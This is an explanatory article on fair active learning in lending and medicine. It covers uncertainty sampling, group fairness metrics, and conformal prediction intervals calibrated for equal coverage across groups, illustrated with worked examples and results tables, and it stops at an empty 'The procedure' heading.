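# Fair active learning: choosing uncertain samples to label without disadvantaging groups

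## How active learning works and what fairness can mean in it

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next to train a machine-learning model. Practitioners use it when examples are plentiful but labels are slow or expensive to get. A hospital may have thousands of brain scans but only a few hours of a radiologist's time to annotate them. A lender may have thousands of applications but can find out who repays only by lending money and waiting. The algorithm usually selects the examples for which the current model's predictions are least certain. The aim is to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels.

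Fair active learning adds the condition that the choice of examples should not disadvantage a group, meaning people who share a value of a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. The condition matters because a model can be less certain about one group than about another. Labeling the examples the model is least certain about may give an under-represented group the labels it lacked. It may also direct many labels to a group whose outcomes more labels won't make more predictable, or miss people about whom the model is confidently wrong. Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan (2021) presented *Fair Active Learning* as the first work on the subject.

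### Labels that cost money and arrive late

One of the two motivating cases in that paper is a loan consultancy that wants to predict which customers will pay on time. It has the education, income and demographics of past borrowers but no record of whether they paid. Experts can find out by checking a borrower's background, but the company cannot check everyone because each check costs money. The other case is predicting at a bail hearing whether a defendant will reoffend, which can't be known until a set period after release has passed. Prior arrests are a quicker substitute for that label, but Anahideh and colleagues regard them as racially biased, an instance of label bias.

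The lender can't check whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, because they never had a loan. This problem is usually called *selective labels*. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in bail, where judges learn about reoffending only among the defendants they release, and in medicine, where only patients who had the test have a final diagnosis. A lender can get labels for the kind of applicant it normally refuses only by lending to some of them.

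*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, alongside 39,579 that it accepted in the ordinary way. Of the random loans, 66% went bad, meaning at least three consecutive months of delinquency, compared with 39% of the ordinary ones. About 1,300 of the random loans failed, some 530 more than would have failed among the same number of ordinary loans. This excess is a reasonable measure of what the labels cost.

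A learner can also pay to get labels sooner. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) analyses a learner with n examples, where a fraction q of the labels arrive before a deadline and the learner can pay to reveal B more immediately. If the learner picks those B at random, the data are worth roughly nq + B labelled examples. For a lender with 10,000 loans, 30% of outcomes known by the deadline and 500 paid checks, that is about 3,500 labelled examples. The result assumes that the learner already knows how likely each outcome is when a label fails to arrive, which a real lender would have to estimate.

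### The loop

Suppose the consultancy has 10,000 past borrowers and money for 500 checks. In active learning, the borrowers are the *pool*, the unlabelled examples from which the algorithm chooses, and the 500 checks are the *budget*.

1. The company checks 50 borrowers drawn at random. These are the *seed set*.
2. It trains a first model on those 50.
3. The model assigns everyone left in the pool a probability of repayment, and a query function turns each probability into a score.
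4. The company makes a *query*: an expert checks the borrower with the highest score and records the outcome.
5. That borrower moves from the pool to the training data and the company retrains the model.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget is gone.

Retraining after every label is slow, so many systems query in batches. *k-Volume* (2026) describes this loop with an initial batch, a fixed size for later batches and a cap on total labels. With a batch size of 50, the company would query nine more batches after the seed set.

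The query function does most of the work. *k-Volume* groups the common ones into families that favour dense regions of the data, a diverse selection, or uncertain predictions. The last of these is *uncertainty sampling*, and its standard score is entropy. For a yes/no label to which the model gives probability p of "yes", the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At p = 0.5 both terms equal 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. At p = 0.9 the terms are about 0.14 and 0.33, so the entropy is about 0.47 bits. A borrower with even odds of repaying is therefore chosen for labelling before one with a predicted 90% chance. Two other popular scores use the probability of the most likely label and the margin between the top two labels. All three scores rank a pool in the same order when the label is binary, such as yes/no (Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier, 2019, *Epistemic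 Uncertainty Sampling*). When the outcome is a number, such as the sum repaid, the width of a prediction interval (a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability) can be used instead.

Active learning is not guaranteed to beat random selection. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, note that most research has focused on methods that work with many labels, and that these can do dramatically worse than random selection when the labeling budget is small. This can happen because a model trained on, say, 50 labels has little evidence behind its probabilities, and almost none for a group with only three members in the seed set.

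### Uncertainty that labels can remove

More observations would remove *reducible uncertainty* (also called epistemic), but not *irreducible uncertainty* (aleatoric), which comes from noise in the outcome itself. For example, someone new to a town does not know whether the morning bus tends to run late, but can find out by using the stop for a few weeks. Even after years, they will not know whether tomorrow's bus will meet a traffic jam. A query adds one more observation, so in principle only reducible uncertainty justifies a query.

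Entropy mixes the two. Nguyen and colleagues separate them by looking at the labelled examples near the one in question. Among all the probabilities of "yes" that still fit those neighbours reasonably well, they ask how strongly any could support "yes" and how strongly any could support "no". With these two degrees of support written π(1) and π(0), each between 0 and 1, they define

$$u_{\text{reducible}}=\min[\pi(1),\pi(0)],\qquad u_{\text{irreducible}}=1-\max[\pi(1),\pi(0)].$$

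Suppose a borrower's known neighbours split evenly between repayment and default. With one of each, the formulas give 0.62 for reducible uncertainty and 0.38 for irreducible uncertainty. With five of each, they give 0.41 and 0.59, and with fifty of each, 0.18 and 0.82. A model that predicts the local repayment rate puts p at 0.5 in all three cases, so the entropy is always 1 bit. Plain uncertainty sampling would therefore query the borrower with a hundred known neighbours as readily as the one with two.

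The borrowers with a hundred evenly split neighbours might come mostly from one group, perhaps because the lender's records capture less of what determines whether that group's members repay. Selecting by entropy would then keep choosing these borrowers for labelling, but the model would hardly improve. *JUCAL* (2026) advises that where irreducible uncertainty dominates, measuring more features of each person is more promising than labelling more people.

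Nguyen and colleagues conjectured that only the reducible part of uncertainty deserves a query, and their experiments gave this promising but not decisive support. A more serious difficulty is that "reducible" doesn't specify which data would reduce the uncertainty. Young (2026) proves this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training data come from one region, where labels are coin flips. In a second region, a single hidden fact determines every label. Any amount of data from the first region leaves the full bit of uncertainty about the second in place, while one label from the second removes it. The same problem can arise in lending, where the two regions correspond to accepted and refused applicants. If a lender has refused nearly everyone in some group, further checks on its past borrowers may provide no information about that group, however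 an algorithm picks them.

Practitioners often estimate reducible uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree, but Young shows that this disagreement can reflect the training procedure instead. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) warns that BALD, another widely used score, is only an estimate of the uncertainty that data could remove in the long run, sometimes with a large error. The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is a sound basis for choosing which samples to label, but any score used to measure it needs to be tested on each group separately.

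### Measuring fairness in the model

Researchers compare groups on several quantities, and groups that are equal on one can be unequal on another. The invented table below shows a model's predictions for 100 loan applicants in each of two groups, with the true outcome known for all of them. A prediction of repayment counts as positive and leads to a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, model predicts repayment | 54 | 35 |
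| Would repay, model predicts default | 6 | 15 |
| Would default, model predicts repayment | 6 | 10 |
| Would default, model predicts default | 34 | 40 |
| Rate of positive predictions | 60% | 45% |
| True repayers recognised | 54 of 60 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Accuracy | 88% | 75% |

The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, here 15 percentage points. The *equal opportunity gap* is the difference in the rate at which the model recognises true positives, here 20 points. As a result, a creditworthy applicant in group B is three times as likely to be refused as one in the other group. The *accuracy gap* is the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups, here 13 points. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lower of the two accuracies, here 75%.

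Closing one gap can leave another open or widen it. Suppose the lender approves 15 more applicants from group B, all of whom default. The demographic parity gap is now zero, but the equal opportunity gap is still 20 points and the accuracy gap has grown to 28. Even a perfect model would have a demographic parity gap, because 60 people in group A would repay and only 50 in group B. Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *FALCON* that perfect accuracy and demographic parity conflict whenever positive outcomes are more common in one group. Worst-group accuracy is useful because it does not improve if a lender closes the accuracy gap by serving group A as badly as group B. In the original example, it would stay at 75%.

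Demographic parity requires only predictions, but the other three measures require true outcomes, which a lender does not have for people it refused. In the table, those people include 6 in group A and 15 in group B who would have repaid. Among approved applicants, the model recognised 54 of 54 repayers in group A and 35 of 35 in group B, so the lender cannot see the 20-point gap. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a decision rule trained to shrink the disparity among accepted people can learn to hide the true disparity in this way.

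### The sample, the model and the burden

The discussion so far has treated fairness as a property of the finished model. In active learning, "equitable" can also describe the make-up of the queried sample (how many queries each group receives) or the burden of being queried (how much supplying a label demands of a person). Papers sometimes mistakenly treat the three as interchangeable, but success on one is little evidence of success on the others.

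Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation*, give a clear example of an unequal model trained on an equal sample. They trained a network to outline the left caudate, a structure deep in the brain, on synthetic scans from two groups. The scans in Group 1 had an extra deformation of that structure. They measured performance with the Dice score, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where 1 is perfect.

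| Training scans | Score on Group 1 | Score on Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 63 from each group | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 126 from Group 1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 126 from Group 2 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Using equal numbers of labels from each group left a gap of 0.05 between their scores, presumably because the deformed structure is harder to outline. Training on Group 1 alone nearly closed the gap, but almost entirely by lowering the score on Group 2, and the lower of the two scores was 0.88 in both cases. When Danaee and colleagues weakened the deformation, equal numbers gave scores of 0.90 and 0.91. So the share of labels that produces equal performance depends on how much harder one group is, which nobody knows before labelling starts.

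The make-up of the sample still matters. A model with no labels from a group can learn only from other people's data, as the 0.75 in the bottom row shows. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) addresses the sample and the classifier separately in a setting like lending, where a decision-maker sees outcomes only for people it accepts. Its method raises the rate at which the decision-maker tries out applicants from under-represented groups, and also constrains the trained classifier. In its experiments, the disparity between groups was smallest when both measures were used.

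The burden that labeling places on the people in a data set is easy to overlook because it is often close to zero. Having a radiologist outline one more archived scan harms no one, but a background check, a biopsy or a police inquiry burdens the person being labeled. Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017), in *Interpretable Active Learning*, observed that groups a model is less certain about are more likely to be queried, and named extra law enforcement scrutiny as one possible harm.

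Tax audits are a large-scale example of this burden. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) picks about 15,000 returns a year by stratified random sampling and examines them nearly line by line. The IRS uses the results to train a model that helps choose its other audits, so each of these random audits is in effect a query. Critics object that many of them fall on people who paid what they owed. Audits can also fall unevenly across groups when the selection ignores the sensitive attribute. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the IRS audits Black taxpayers between 2.9 and 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers, although it does not use race to select returns. This estimate covers tax audits generally, not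 just the ones that train a model.

Making a model fair can conflict with sharing the burden of data collection fairly. In *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) proposed collecting more information about people who are harder to classify. They meant extra features at the time of a decision, not extra training labels, but the following objection applies to both. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that such methods put a "burden of surveillance" on groups already under heavy observation and leave the privileged group alone. It adds that the same question can be riskier for some people than for others, since disclosing gender identity exposes a transgender person to discrimination that others do not face.

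The objection matters little for archived scans but a good deal for police checks. Even for police checks, the extra queries may be justified, because the group that bears them may also gain the most from a better model. But the comparison should include the burden of these queries. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which covers targeted label collection in lending and healthcare, recommends weighing the burden on each subgroup when designing the collection and seeking appropriate consent or authorisation.

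In lending, it is unclear whether being selected for labeling helps or harms a person. Checking an old loan intrudes on the borrower without benefiting them. Making a loan to learn its outcome gives money to someone the lender might otherwise have refused, but two in three of Monedo's randomly approved borrowers ended up months behind on their payments.

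## Building prediction intervals whose widths can be compared across groups

Ranking a pool by the width of prediction intervals works only if a given width indicates the same uncertainty for everyone. If a lender expects one borrower to repay between 4,500 and 5,000 euros and another to repay between 1,000 and 5,000, the lender seems surer about the first.

Widths are comparable only if the intervals have the same coverage, because allowing an interval to miss more often makes it narrower. With normally distributed errors, an interval with 90% coverage is 28% wider than one with 80% coverage. If two groups were equally hard to predict but one had 90% coverage and the other 80%, their widths would differ by that much, and the lender would mistake the gap for a difference in uncertainty.

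### From a prediction to an interval

Conformal prediction sets the coverage with labelled examples that the model did not train on. In its common form, *split conformal prediction*, the steps are:

1. Split the labelled examples at random into a training set and a calibration set of n examples.
2. Train any model on the training set.
3. Give each calibration example a score for how badly the prediction fits the true outcome. The simplest score is the absolute error.
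4. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of misses the user will accept. Call this score Q.
5. For a new person, keep every outcome that would score Q or less.

Suppose the lender has 99 calibration borrowers and accepts a 10% miss rate. Q is then the 90th smallest error. If that error is 800 euros, a borrower with a prediction of 3,900 euros gets an interval from 3,100 to 4,700 euros.

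The guarantee holds because a new borrower from the same population is equally likely to take any place among the 100 scores, and so has a 90% chance of landing among the 90 smallest. It holds even for a bad model, whose large errors just make the intervals wide. But the calibration borrowers and the new borrower must be *exchangeable*, which means that any ordering of them is equally likely. Borrowers whom an algorithm picked because they looked uncertain don't meet this condition, so a lender who uses active learning has to spend part of the budget on a random calibration set.

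The 90% coverage is also an average over all the calibration sets the lender might have drawn. With 99 examples, coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 9 examples, the standard deviation is about 9 points, and with fewer than 9, only an infinitely wide interval guarantees 90% coverage.

Absolute errors give everyone an interval of the same width, which is useless for ranking a pool. *Conformalized quantile regression* (CQR) solves this by training two models instead of one. For 90% coverage, the lower model estimates the value that a person's outcome has a 5% chance of falling below, and the upper model the value it has a 95% chance of falling below. The range between them is already a rough interval, and it is wider for people whose outcomes vary more. CQR then corrects it with the score

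$$E=\max\big(\text{lower}(x)-y,\; y-\text{upper}(x)\big),$$

where x stands for the person's features and y for the true outcome. The score is positive if the outcome lies outside the rough interval and negative if it lies inside. In both cases its size is the distance to the nearest end. If the models put a borrower between 3,000 and 4,500 euros and the borrower repays 4,800, the score is 300. Had the borrower repaid 3,200, it would be −200.

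Q comes from the sorted scores as before, and the final interval is

$$C(x)=[\,\text{lower}(x)-Q,\;\text{upper}(x)+Q\,].$$

If Q is 150, this borrower's interval runs from 2,850 to 4,650. When the two models produce intervals that are too wide, Q is negative and the correction narrows them.

### Equal coverage in each group

A single Q guarantees the target across the whole population but not within each group. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, proposed that intervals should reach the target in every group, a standard they named *equalized coverage*:

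$$P\big(Y\in C(X,A)\mid A=a\big)\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{for every group } a.$$

Their method changes one step of CQR. For a person in group a, Q comes only from the scores of calibration examples in group a. The two quantile models can still be trained on data from all groups. If no two scores tie, a group's coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is now the number of calibration examples from that group.

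They tested this on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), a US survey that records how much medical care people use. The data covered 15,656 people, and the outcome was the logarithm of one plus a utilisation score. The target coverage was 90%.

| Method | Non-white: coverage | Non-white: width | White: coverage | White: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-type errors, one Q | 92.0% | 2.91 | 87.1% | 2.91 |
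| Absolute-type errors, Q per group | 90.4% | 2.74 | 90.2% | 3.15 |
| CQR, one Q | 90.5% | 2.53 | 89.4% | 3.08 |
| CQR, Q per group | 90.2% | 2.53 | 90.1% | 3.10 |

In the top row, the widths suggest that the model's predictions are equally uncertain for both groups. Once each group has its own Q, white participants' intervals are 15% wider. CQR came close to equal coverage even with one Q because its two models had already captured most of the difference in spread, but it isn't guaranteed to do so. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) reports that bands for future brain volumes covered Black and Asian participants too rarely when everyone had the same correction. Calibrating by group widened these participants' bands and brought their coverage to the target.

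Training one pair of models on everyone also worked slightly better than training a separate pair for each group. With separate pairs, the CQR widths were 2.57 and 3.20. A small group therefore needs only enough labels to estimate its own Q, not enough to train its own pair of models.

Romano and colleagues considered the objection that wider intervals for one group are themselves unfair. They answered that decision-makers should see the difference, and that the next step is to find its cause. Collecting more data on the group or measuring features that better predict its outcomes may narrow the intervals. The width alone does not show how much of the uncertainty can be reduced.

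### Equal coverage among people with similar outcomes

Prediction intervals can have equal coverage for men and women overall but unequal coverage for poor men and poor women. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression*, found this in Adult, a census data set used to predict salary. They calibrated the intervals by gender and then sorted people into ten equal-sized bins by actual salary. In the lowest bin, the intervals covered about 65% of the men but only 55% of the women. If a man's interval in that bin is wider than a woman's, the reason may be the higher coverage for men rather than greater uncertainty about his salary.

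Their alternative, *Equal Opportunity of Coverage* (EOC), compares people who have the same outcome:

$$P(\text{covered}\mid A=a,\,Y=y)=P(\text{covered}\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for all } a \text{ and } y,$$

together with overall coverage of at least 1 − α. It relates to equalized coverage much as the equal opportunity gap relates to the demographic parity gap. EOC does not require good coverage at each outcome, only the same coverage for each group. If intervals contained the true salary of just 55% of poor men and 55% of poor women, they could still satisfy EOC, provided that better coverage at other salaries brought the overall rate to the target.

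### Binned Fair Quantile Regression

To bring intervals closer to EOC, Wang and colleagues developed Binned Fair Quantile Regression (BFQR). It starts from the same lower and upper models as CQR and changes the calibration:

1. Sort the calibration outcomes into M bins with equal numbers of people. Their main experiments used 20.
2. Choose a coverage rate for each bin, such that the rates average 1 − α.
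3. For each combination of group and bin, find the correction Q that gives this group the bin's coverage rate. Men and women in a bin share a coverage rate but usually need different corrections.
4. For a new person, whose outcome and therefore bin are unknown, try every bin in turn. Widen the model's range by the correction for the person's group and that bin, and keep only the part that lies inside the bin.
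5. Join the parts.

Suppose there are three bins with edges at 0, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 euros, and the models predict an interval of 1,200 to 3,500 euros for a borrower. The corrections for the borrower's group are 300 in the lowest bin, −100 in the middle one and 400 in the highest.

| Bin | Corrected range | Part inside the bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 900 to 3,800 | 900 to 1,000 |
| 1,000 to 3,000 | 1,300 to 3,400 | 1,300 to 3,000 |
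| 3,000 to 5,000 | 800 to 3,900 | 3,000 to 3,900 |

The result is two separate intervals, 900 to 1,000 and 1,300 to 3,900. A variant that Wang and colleagues call BFQR* fills the gap and returns a single interval, 900 to 3,900.

The coverage rates in step 2 can differ between bins, and BFQR chooses them to minimise the average width. Raising one bin's coverage from 98% to 99% usually adds much more width than raising another's from 50% to 51%. The algorithm starts with the rates that ordinary split conformal prediction would produce. It then repeatedly moves a little coverage from a bin where the reduction saves a lot of width to one where the increase adds little. It stops when the remaining gain is no larger than the error in estimating it.

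If the rates are fixed in advance, coverage in each group and bin is at least the chosen rate and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples in that group and bin. But BFQR chooses its rates using the same calibration examples, so this guarantee does not strictly apply to the finished procedure. Choosing the rates with a separate set of labelled examples would restore it.

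The need for labels is a bigger obstacle in active learning. If the loan consultancy set aside 100 of its 500 background checks for calibration, 20 bins would hold five borrowers each before any split by group. In a bin with four borrowers from one group and one from the other, the bound on the excess would be 20 percentage points for the larger group and 50 for the smaller. Fewer bins would help, but each would combine people with less similar outcomes. In a simulation with 100,000 examples, EOC performed best with 10 bins, among five settings from 1 to 50.

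### Results on Adult and MEPS

Wang and colleagues compared BFQR with five other methods, repeating each experiment on 100 random splits with a 90% coverage target. The EOC gap below is the largest difference in coverage between groups within each bin, averaged over 20 bins and given in percentage points. Group-calibrated CQR is Romano and colleagues' method. Outcome-calibrated CQR is designed to give the same coverage at every outcome, and demographic-parity CQR gives the interval's endpoints the same distribution in each group.

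| Adult | EOC gap | Mean width | Men covered | Women covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQR | 5.0 | 93,951 | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| Group-calibrated CQR | 5.0 | 93,994 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Demographic-parity CQR | 3.6 | 147,253 | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Outcome-calibrated CQR | 3.9 | 160,108 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| BFQR | 3.1 | 91,970 | 91.0% | 89.6% |
| BFQR* | 2.9 | 93,689 | 91.9% | 90.1% |

| MEPS | EOC gap | Mean width | White covered | Non-white covered |
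|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQR | 6.5 | 32.1 | 89.8% | 89.9% |
| Group-calibrated CQR | 6.5 | 32.1 | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Demographic-parity CQR | 0.9 | 36.6 | 87.9% | 93.2% |
| Outcome-calibrated CQR | 5.3 | 160.7 | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| BFQR | 4.0 | 23.1 | 92.7% | 88.5% |
| BFQR* | 3.0 | 24.0 | 93.8% | 89.9% |

The fifth baseline, MultiValid Predictor, had larger EOC gaps (5.5 on Adult and 8.3 on MEPS) and wider intervals than group-calibrated CQR on both data sets.

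BFQR cut the EOC gap by about two fifths on both data sets compared with group-calibrated CQR, and its intervals were 2% narrower on Adult and 28% narrower on MEPS. But on MEPS its coverage of non-white participants fell to 88.5%, which is below the target and 4.2 points lower than its coverage of white participants. If errors were normally distributed, this difference in coverage alone would make white participants' intervals about 14% wider, even if both groups were equally hard to predict. BFQR* raised coverage of non-white participants to 89.9% and widened the intervals by less than 4%, so it is the better choice, but coverage still differed by almost 4 points between the groups.

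BFQR's narrow intervals on MEPS deserve some suspicion because the method achieves them by covering hard-to-predict outcomes less often. Outcome-calibrated CQR needed intervals seven times as wide to cover every range of outcomes equally, so some outcomes must be very hard to predict. In medical use, the patients with these outcomes are presumably those who need the most care, and they are the ones it is most important for a health service not to miss. Wang and colleagues note that a user can fix the coverage rate of a particular bin and let the algorithm adjust the others.

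Part of each EOC gap is also due to chance. If the MEPS test set was a fifth of the 15,656 people Romano and colleagues used, each of the 20 bins held about 157 people. Even if two groups both had true coverage of 90%, their measured coverage would then differ by about 4 points in a typical bin. So BFQR's gap of 4.0 on MEPS may be mostly noise, but the 6.5 for group-calibrated CQR probably is not.

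### Whether the two standards exclude each other

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that equalized coverage and EOC cannot both hold if outcomes differ between groups and coverage differs between outcomes. They advise practitioners to trade one off against the other. The theorem is true when the outcome has only two possible values, but not in general.

Under EOC, everyone with outcome y has the same coverage, c(y), whatever their group. A group's overall coverage is the average of c(y), weighted by the share p(y) of the group with each outcome. Groups A and B therefore have equal coverage exactly when

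$$\sum_y c(y)\,\big[p_A(y)-p_B(y)\big]=0.$$

With only two outcomes, 0 and 1, the shares in each group sum to one, and the condition reduces to

$$\big[c(1)-c(0)\big]\big[p_A(1)-p_B(1)\big]=0.$$

One of the brackets must be zero, so either coverage does not depend on the outcome or the groups have the same outcomes. With three or more outcomes, the differences can cancel out. Suppose borrowers repay none, part or all of a loan:

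| | None | Part | All | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | |
| Share of group B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Coverage in both groups | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

Average coverage is 0.16 + 0.40 + 0.32 = 0.88 for group A and 0.32 + 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.88 for group B. Both standards hold at a target of 88%, even though the groups have different outcomes and coverage depends on the outcome. Raising 0.8 to 0.85 gives both groups 0.91, which meets a 90% target.

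The paper's one-line proof assumes that if coverage is independent of group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, then the outcome must be independent of either group or coverage. This step fails when the outcome has more than two values, and the paper is about continuous outcomes. Wang and colleagues also read their experiments as confirming the theorem. The clearest case is a simulation in which demographic-parity CQR nearly achieved EOC while covering only 71% of one group. One method missing equalized coverage does not show that every method must.

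The remaining drawback is wider intervals. With 20 bins and two groups, BFQR has 20 coverage rates to set, and holding each group's overall coverage at 90% would add only two equations. Setting every rate to 90% always satisfies both, but the outcome-calibrated results suggest that this could make the intervals much wider. Nobody appears to have tested how much narrower they would be under the best solution. A lender could find out by adding the two equations to BFQR's width minimisation.

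Users may also not need exactly equal coverage across groups. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) lets the user set the largest acceptable difference in coverage, and its equal-opportunity version compares coverage between groups among people with the same true label. *FedCF* (2025), which extends the framework to data held in several places, emphasizes that it limits the coverage gap without aiming to close it.

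Wang and colleagues suggest using EOC to guide sample selection in active learning, but they did not test this. EOC has a weakness here because a lender choosing whom to query knows people's groups but not their outcomes. The intervals it compares should therefore have the same coverage in each group as a whole. Group-calibrated CQR provides this with far fewer calibration labels than EOC needs. Checking coverage by outcome bin can then reveal any hidden gap like the one on Adult.

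### Groups that nobody named in advance

Calibrating by group requires someone to name the groups, and combining attributes quickly produces too many of them. The Nursery data set, which records applications to nursery schools, has five attributes that might matter for fairness, including the parents' occupation and the family's finances. These define 216 combinations, so 2,500 calibration examples would leave an average of about 12 for each.

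Zhou and Sesia (2024), in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, calibrate only for the attribute that seems to need it. Their method, AFCP, is for classification, where conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels and the size of the set corresponds to the width of an interval. AFCP leaves out each calibration example in turn and records whether a set calibrated on the others would miss its label. If a group's miss rate is significantly above the target, AFCP selects the attribute that defines that group. For each new person, it then calibrates on people with the same value of that attribute and adds the resulting labels to the person's ordinary prediction set. In simulated diagnosis data, one group made up 10% of patients and was harder to diagnose. Ordinary sets included the correct label too rarely for this group, while AFCP reached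 roughly the target rate with sets that were not much larger on average. With only 200 examples for training and calibration together, AFCP often selected no attribute or the wrong one.

AFCP can miss a group that no single attribute reveals. If a model does badly on white women and Black men, its average performance by race and by sex may look fine. In *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to search for the group with the lowest coverage, subject to a minimum size. In their simulation of such a group, their method, FAREG, was the only one to keep its coverage at 90% for every sample size. A version of AFCP that selects two attributes did so with 500 or more examples, but its prediction sets were considerably larger.

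They also measured how low the coverage of prediction sets can fall within a group. In a simulation where overall coverage was about 90%, a search among groups with at least a tenth of the people found one with 58% coverage, and a search among groups with at least half found one with 83%. Some of this shortfall is due to chance, since a search through many groups also turns up those that happened to do badly in the test data. A group defined by a neural network can also be hard to describe, which makes it hard to decide what to do for its members.

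Critics more often complain that these methods protect people by giving them sets too large to be useful. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, report that on hospital records both AFCP and FAREG often improved coverage of sensitive groups but made the sets much larger. Their own method needs no group labels. It learns a few typical patterns of error and describes each patient as a mixture of them. It uses the mixture to compute a percentile for how unusual a given error is for that kind of patient, then calibrates on this percentile instead of the raw score. They prove that the method keeps the guarantee on overall coverage. Coverage is equal across subgroups only to the extent that the learned mixtures are correct.

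*Posterior Conformal Prediction* (2024) keeps the coverage guarantee for each gender and extends it to people whose features are untypical of their gender. In its test, coverage was about 90% for both typical and untypical people. The extension holds only asymptotically, as the calibration set grows, so it is less useful when labels are scarce.

Finer groups also matter for reading widths that are already calibrated. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, show that a comparison of average set sizes can point the opposite way from the comparison within every occupation. The same arithmetic applies to interval widths, as in this invented example:

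| | Group A: share | Group A: width | Group B: share | Group B: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 80% | 1,200 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Self-employed | 20% | 3,200 | 80% | 3,000 |
| Average width | | 1,600 | | 2,600 |

Group A has wider intervals than group B in both kinds of work, but its average width is 1,000 euros lower because most of its members have salaries. A lender who looked only at the averages would conclude that the model's predictions are less certain for group B. Gao and colleagues separate differences in uncertainty from differences in group makeup by reweighting the groups to resemble each other on chosen characteristics, then averaging again. They also adjust the scores within each occupation, raising them for the better-covered group and lowering them for the other, before calibrating by group. This shrinks the differences in coverage within occupations and keeps the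 coverage guarantee for each group.

### Equal coverage or equal set size

Equalized coverage was the usual standard of fairness in conformal prediction until researchers tested what happens when people use prediction sets. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) paid 600 people to do one of three tasks: name a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, name it from a written biography, or recognise the emotion in a voice recording. Some participants worked without prediction sets, while others saw sets calibrated with either one threshold for everyone or a separate threshold for each age group or gender.

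The benefit of the sets is the odds of a correct answer with them divided by the odds without them. The last column below shows the benefit for the most-helped group divided by the benefit for the least-helped group, so 1 means all groups gained equally. Each cell gives the figure for a single threshold shared by all groups, then the figure for a separate threshold per group.

| Task | Coverage gap (points) | Gap in average set size (labels) | Ratio of benefits |
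|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11.4, then 2.6 | 0.75, then 3.16 | 1.26, then 1.51 |
| Biographies | 2.7, then 0.0 | 0.03, then 0.43 | 1.12, then 1.33 |
| Voices | 3.9, then 0.6 | 0.07, then 0.71 | 1.01, then 1.28 |

Equalizing coverage made the benefits less equal in all three tasks, probably because it adds labels to the sets of the group that is harder for the model to classify, and longer sets help people less. With photographs of older people, participants did slightly worse with the group-calibrated sets than with no sets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

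Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set size instead, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence against equal coverage. When they built sets to reach a chosen average size, set sizes in the biography task differed by only 0.01 labels between genders, but the ratio of benefits was still 1.34, about as unequal as with group calibration.

In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to five conformal methods and four data sets, using language models in place of human participants. On every data set, methods with smaller gaps in set size tended to benefit groups more equally, while methods with smaller coverage gaps tended to benefit them less equally. Each trend is based on only five methods, and the language models' results only roughly matched people's. In the three tasks with human data, group calibration was less fair for both, but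 the excess benefit for voices was 79% with language models and 28% with people. Liu and colleagues recommend setting a separate threshold for each cluster of similarly difficult labels and using the same thresholds for all groups.

These experiments concern sets that someone reads before making a decision. When an algorithm instead uses intervals to measure uncertainty and choose whom to query, forcing their average width to be equal across groups would hide differences in uncertainty between those groups. A lender may therefore need two outputs from one model: intervals with equal coverage in each group for deciding which borrowers to check, and a format tested on loan officers for deciding who gets a loan.

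## Using interval width to choose what to label

Wang and colleagues mention active learning in one sentence, which says that equal opportunity of coverage might let a model "label the most uncertain samples in a fair manner". They describe no procedure, and nobody appears to have published a test since. A lender who wants to try the idea has to build a procedure from parts that researchers have studied separately.

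### The procedure

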